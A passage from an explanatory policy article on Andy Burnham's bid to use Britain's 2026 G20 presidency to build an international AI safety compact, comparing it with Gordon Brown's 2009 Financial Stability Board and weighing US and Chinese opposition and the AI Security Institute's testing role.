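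In September, Burnham was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026)). His government was not among the Call's first signatories but had joined the Paris declaration by 10 November. Two days later it agreed to work with Norway on subjects including AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

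Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global safeguards, but only with the United States and China on board, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). In October, the think tank's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had put more emphasis on middle powers, arguing that they increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Politico's December analysis, which the Greek outlet Enikos summarised, lists more obstacles to Burnham's "coalition of the willing", including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable.

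Much of this dispute is about what the coalition is for. If it is meant to stop superintelligence, it has to restrain American and Chinese laboratories, and Britain cannot do that by persuading Norway and Canada. Britain and its partners could still test models, protect whistleblowers, share incident reports and set conditions for selling AI in their own markets.

Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did after the financial crisis of 2008, when Britain last chaired the G20. Leaders at Brown's London summit in 2009 set up the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial rules. Its standards are not legally binding, but national regulators write many of them into their own rules. An AI compact could work the same way, with scientists agreeing on tests and each government making them compulsory.

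In 2009, banks had already failed and the United States wanted an agreement. Burnham has no comparable crisis or US support. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a text. Eight of its 19 member countries and the European Commission have signed the Call or the Paris declaration. The other 11 countries include the United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia.

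A compact that all of them would sign might contain little more than the principle of human control and a system for reporting incidents. Xi Jinping already says AI must remain under human control, and the United States and China are setting up their own incident channel. Inspections or limits on training would be much harder to include because President Trump rejects any global scheme to control AI. Burnham could pursue stricter rules outside the G20, as Canada pursued the landmine ban outside the UN's consensus talks, but the two leading AI powers would be free to ignore them.

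Britain can offer willing states the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which Burnham has said other countries may use. This would help governments such as Kenya's or Sierra Leone's that could not easily test frontier models themselves. The November budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting public services. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation, and Burnham has only asked them to be transparent. He could require transparency from Google DeepMind's operations in London, which would give Britain more direct influence over a leading developer than any other middle power has.

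Before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for them to discuss. Britain takes over the G20 presidency later that month. If the standards include a measurable level of risk at which a developer must stop, they will go further than anything governments signed in the autumn.
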